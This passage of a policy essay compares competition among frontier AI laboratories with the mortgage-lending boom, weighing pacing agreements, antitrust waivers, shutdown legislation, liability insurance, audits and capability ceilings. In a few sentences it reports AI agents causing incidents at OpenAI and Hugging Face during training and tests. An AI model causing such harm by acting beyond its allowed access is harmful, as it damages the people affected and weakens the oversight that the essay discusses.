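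Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, cooperation between industry and democratic governments on the pace of development, and coordination with China. It went further than Prince had by asking for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits on pace (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But Amodei also wrote that regulating all the leading American companies would be the most effective method, because it would reach those unwilling to cooperate (quoted in *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, The American Conservative).

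He was right to want both. A waiver lets companies make promises to each other, but in the payoff table for Citigroup's buyout loans, a bank that trusted its rival's promise still gained by breaking its own unless it faced a penalty.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, according to Reuters. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass a common level of capability until they could monitor their models better. On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation, including a waiting period (60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker) before a new model may help build its successor. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours, proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass humans.

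It is unclear whether companies need a waiver. An agreement to slow down could count as a restriction of output, which American antitrust law treats harshly, and Holland & Knight think the existing exemptions give only partial protection. Lawfare has published a milder proposal, in which the authorities would announce that they will weigh the benefits and harms of good-faith safety research instead of treating it as automatically illegal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Anthropic had earlier asked for such guidance. The guidance would probably cover sharing a test for dangerous behaviour, but it might not cover an agreement on when to release the next model.

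Critics think the request serves the companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. The American Conservative argues that heavy rules would crush new competitors and leave Anthropic in a cartel. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Private-equity borrowers could have made a similar complaint about Prince's request.

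Paulson's memoir gave some independent support for Prince's sincerity. The evidence of sincerity in AI is more mixed. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals to require outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Altman had told reporters that independent federal auditing made a lot of sense. A company might honestly prefer one federal rule to many state ones, but defeating the state rules before a federal one exists would leave it with no audit requirement.

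The government mostly refused to slow AI down. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and Bessent said it could not pause because China would not. The administration did agree with China on a channel for reporting incidents, and it sponsored a voluntary accord with the main companies. Members of Congress introduced bills, one of which would require companies to be able to shut down a model. thezvi puts the bill's maximum fine at about $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so a company could keep a model running, pay the fine and still be better off than if it shut the model down. He expects a court order to matter more than the fine.

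Bessent raises the familiar objection that a rule covers only the firms a government supervises. A Chinese developer could continue after an American law stopped its rivals, much as unsupervised lenders could keep making buyout loans. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That leaves room for a two- or three-month waiting period, unless companies have to repeat it so often that they lose their lead.

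### Small accidents and final ones

Defection is self-limiting if the company responsible soon suffers the consequences. This happened to some extent in 2026. OpenAI's agents caused trouble in July, and within three months the company had halted training twice and given up a release. Countrywide, by contrast, kept lending despite years of written warnings, partly because its loans looked good while house prices rose.

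After several minor incidents, none of them costly, a company may also wrongly conclude that its safeguards are adequate, as banks did after years of low defaults. OpenAI had a second round of trouble soon after the first.

AI development also differs from lending in that its products can speed up further development. A mortgage lender that got ahead had more money and market share, but its loans did not help it design better loans. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker. If a better model helps its owner build the next one sooner, a small advantage from an early release could grow, and companies that wait could fall further behind.

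AI companies may also go unrewarded for caution. A cautious bank could hope to survive the crash and end up ahead, as Toronto-Dominion did. Suppose an AI company gives up $2 billion a year for five years by being careful, then wins customers worth $30 billion after a rival's accident. It comes out $20 billion ahead. But if three out of four such accidents lead governments to shut down the whole industry, or leave little of the economy it served, the careful company gains an average of $7.5 billion from an accident, less than the $10 billion it gave up.

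Less extreme accidents can also hurt careful companies. Trout compares the possible damage to the industry's reputation with the damage from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. Cautious banks suffered a milder form of this harm when they paid to refill the deposit-insurance fund.

### The case for moving quickly

Amodei wants a slower pace but rejects a full pause. He argues that stopping is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the benefits for medicine, science and reducing poverty are too great to give up. He adds that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. His "Race to the Top" also works best for a leading company, since others are more likely to copy the leader.

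Another advantage of early release is that thousands of customers would find problems in a week that a company could still miss after two more years of private testing. Weaker agents also do less damage while people learn. This is a good argument for releasing modest systems early, but it doesn't justify giving agents wide access to other people's computers. The incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere also happened during companies' own training and tests, where customers could not have warned anyone.

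In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that staying in front also pushes everyone else to go faster. He believes Anthropic's safety standard is still far too low. If he is right, competitors who match it are not much safer, and the whole industry has reached the danger sooner. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

Mortgage lenders could also argue that caution would forgo benefits, since looser standards let more families buy homes. But many of those families lost their homes, and easy credit seems to have added little to output. AI may well do better, but forgone benefits count against caution only if they would have arrived.

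### Whether competition is the right explanation

Competition may explain less than the companies say. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It that argues for a halt to superhuman AI, grants that game-theoretic explanations have some truth to them. An engineer may think that his work barely changes the odds of disaster, and that he might as well be well paid. But the essay argues that such explanations are overdone, and gives more weight to ordinary optimism, a profession that has grown used to extreme risk, and people who repeat the arguments about danger without quite believing them.

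The essay compares AI with bridge building, where engineers aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over 50 years. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25%. The essay also notes that OpenAI's founders did not at first justify their work by pointing to China, so competition with China cannot be why they began.

Economists had a similar dispute about whether bankers knew the risk or shared a widespread mistake about house prices. The evidence of awareness is stronger for AI. Lehman's analysts gave their worst case a probability of 5% in a report to investors, while Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. A company whose senior people say such things can't later claim it was unaware of the danger. Those people may still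 sincerely think that their own participation makes the outcome better, a defence that no mortgage lender could plausibly have offered.

If competition drives the companies, they should slow down once a rule binds all of them. If optimism drives them, they would have less reason to slow down and would probably look for exceptions. Nobody can test this without such a rule. The voluntary pauses of 2026 suggest that the companies can slow down when they are frightened enough, which fits neither an inescapable race nor complete indifference to risk.

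### Liability, insurance and audits

Bank capital absorbs losses and gives the owners something to lose. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent. Money can cover the loss on a failed loan, but it cannot undo an irreversible harm, and they conclude that nothing substitutes for prevention. This conclusion depends on their assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. Review may work if a person must approve an action before the agent takes it, though one could equally call that prevention.

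Liability can still serve one purpose of capital, which is to give owners something to lose, but they can lose no more than the company is worth. For example, a company worth $100 billion might have agents with a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and it could halve that chance by spending $2 billion a year. This would save the public an average of $5 billion a year (0.5% of $1 trillion). The company would save only $0.5 billion (0.5% of $100 billion), so it will not spend the $2 billion.

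Compulsory insurance could change that. An insurer covering the whole trillion would need to charge about $10 billion a year, or $5 billion if the company took the precaution. The company would save $5 billion in premiums by spending $2 billion. This works only if the insurer can check whether the company took the precaution. If the insurer can't, the premium stays the same either way, and the company has even less reason to be careful because the insurer will cover the loss.

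Trout proposes a narrow version, in which developers would have to insure against catastrophes rather than routine claims. He would prefer that they use one specialized insurer that they own together, and he would not let them insure themselves through a subsidiary. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research. He also acknowledges that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business, or encouraged superficial compliance by their clients.

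AIG insured banks against losses on mortgage securities, and it needed a rescue itself in 2008 when those losses came all at once. An insurer with only a handful of AI developers as clients would be badly diversified, and some of those clients might be vulnerable to the same fault. Insurance could probably improve how companies handle accidents costing a few billion dollars, but no private insurer could pay out $1 trillion, so the public would still bear the cost of the largest accidents.

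Audits could help insurers and regulators understand the risks of AI systems. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed independent organizations to test models, and a regulator to have the power to block releases. Clayton lacked that power and could not stop banks from buying the mortgages it rejected. Evaluators' standards may also depend on who pays them. Securitizers paid the rating agencies, and the agencies' standards suffered. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A levy on all developers, with a public body choosing the evaluators, would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess.

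The closest counterpart to a simple leverage limit may be a rule that needs no estimate of risk. Amodei's waiting period is one, since it would apply to every frontier model however safe its developer thought it was. Pachocki's common ceiling on capability is more ambitious, but it requires a way to measure capability. One option is to test how well a model predicts the next piece of text in a fixed sample. On OpenAI's internal code, the prediction error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. Exame notes that each company uses different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. A developer could therefore stay within the limit with a model more capable than its score indicated, much as banks met their capital requirements by holding securities that the rules counted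 as safer than they were.
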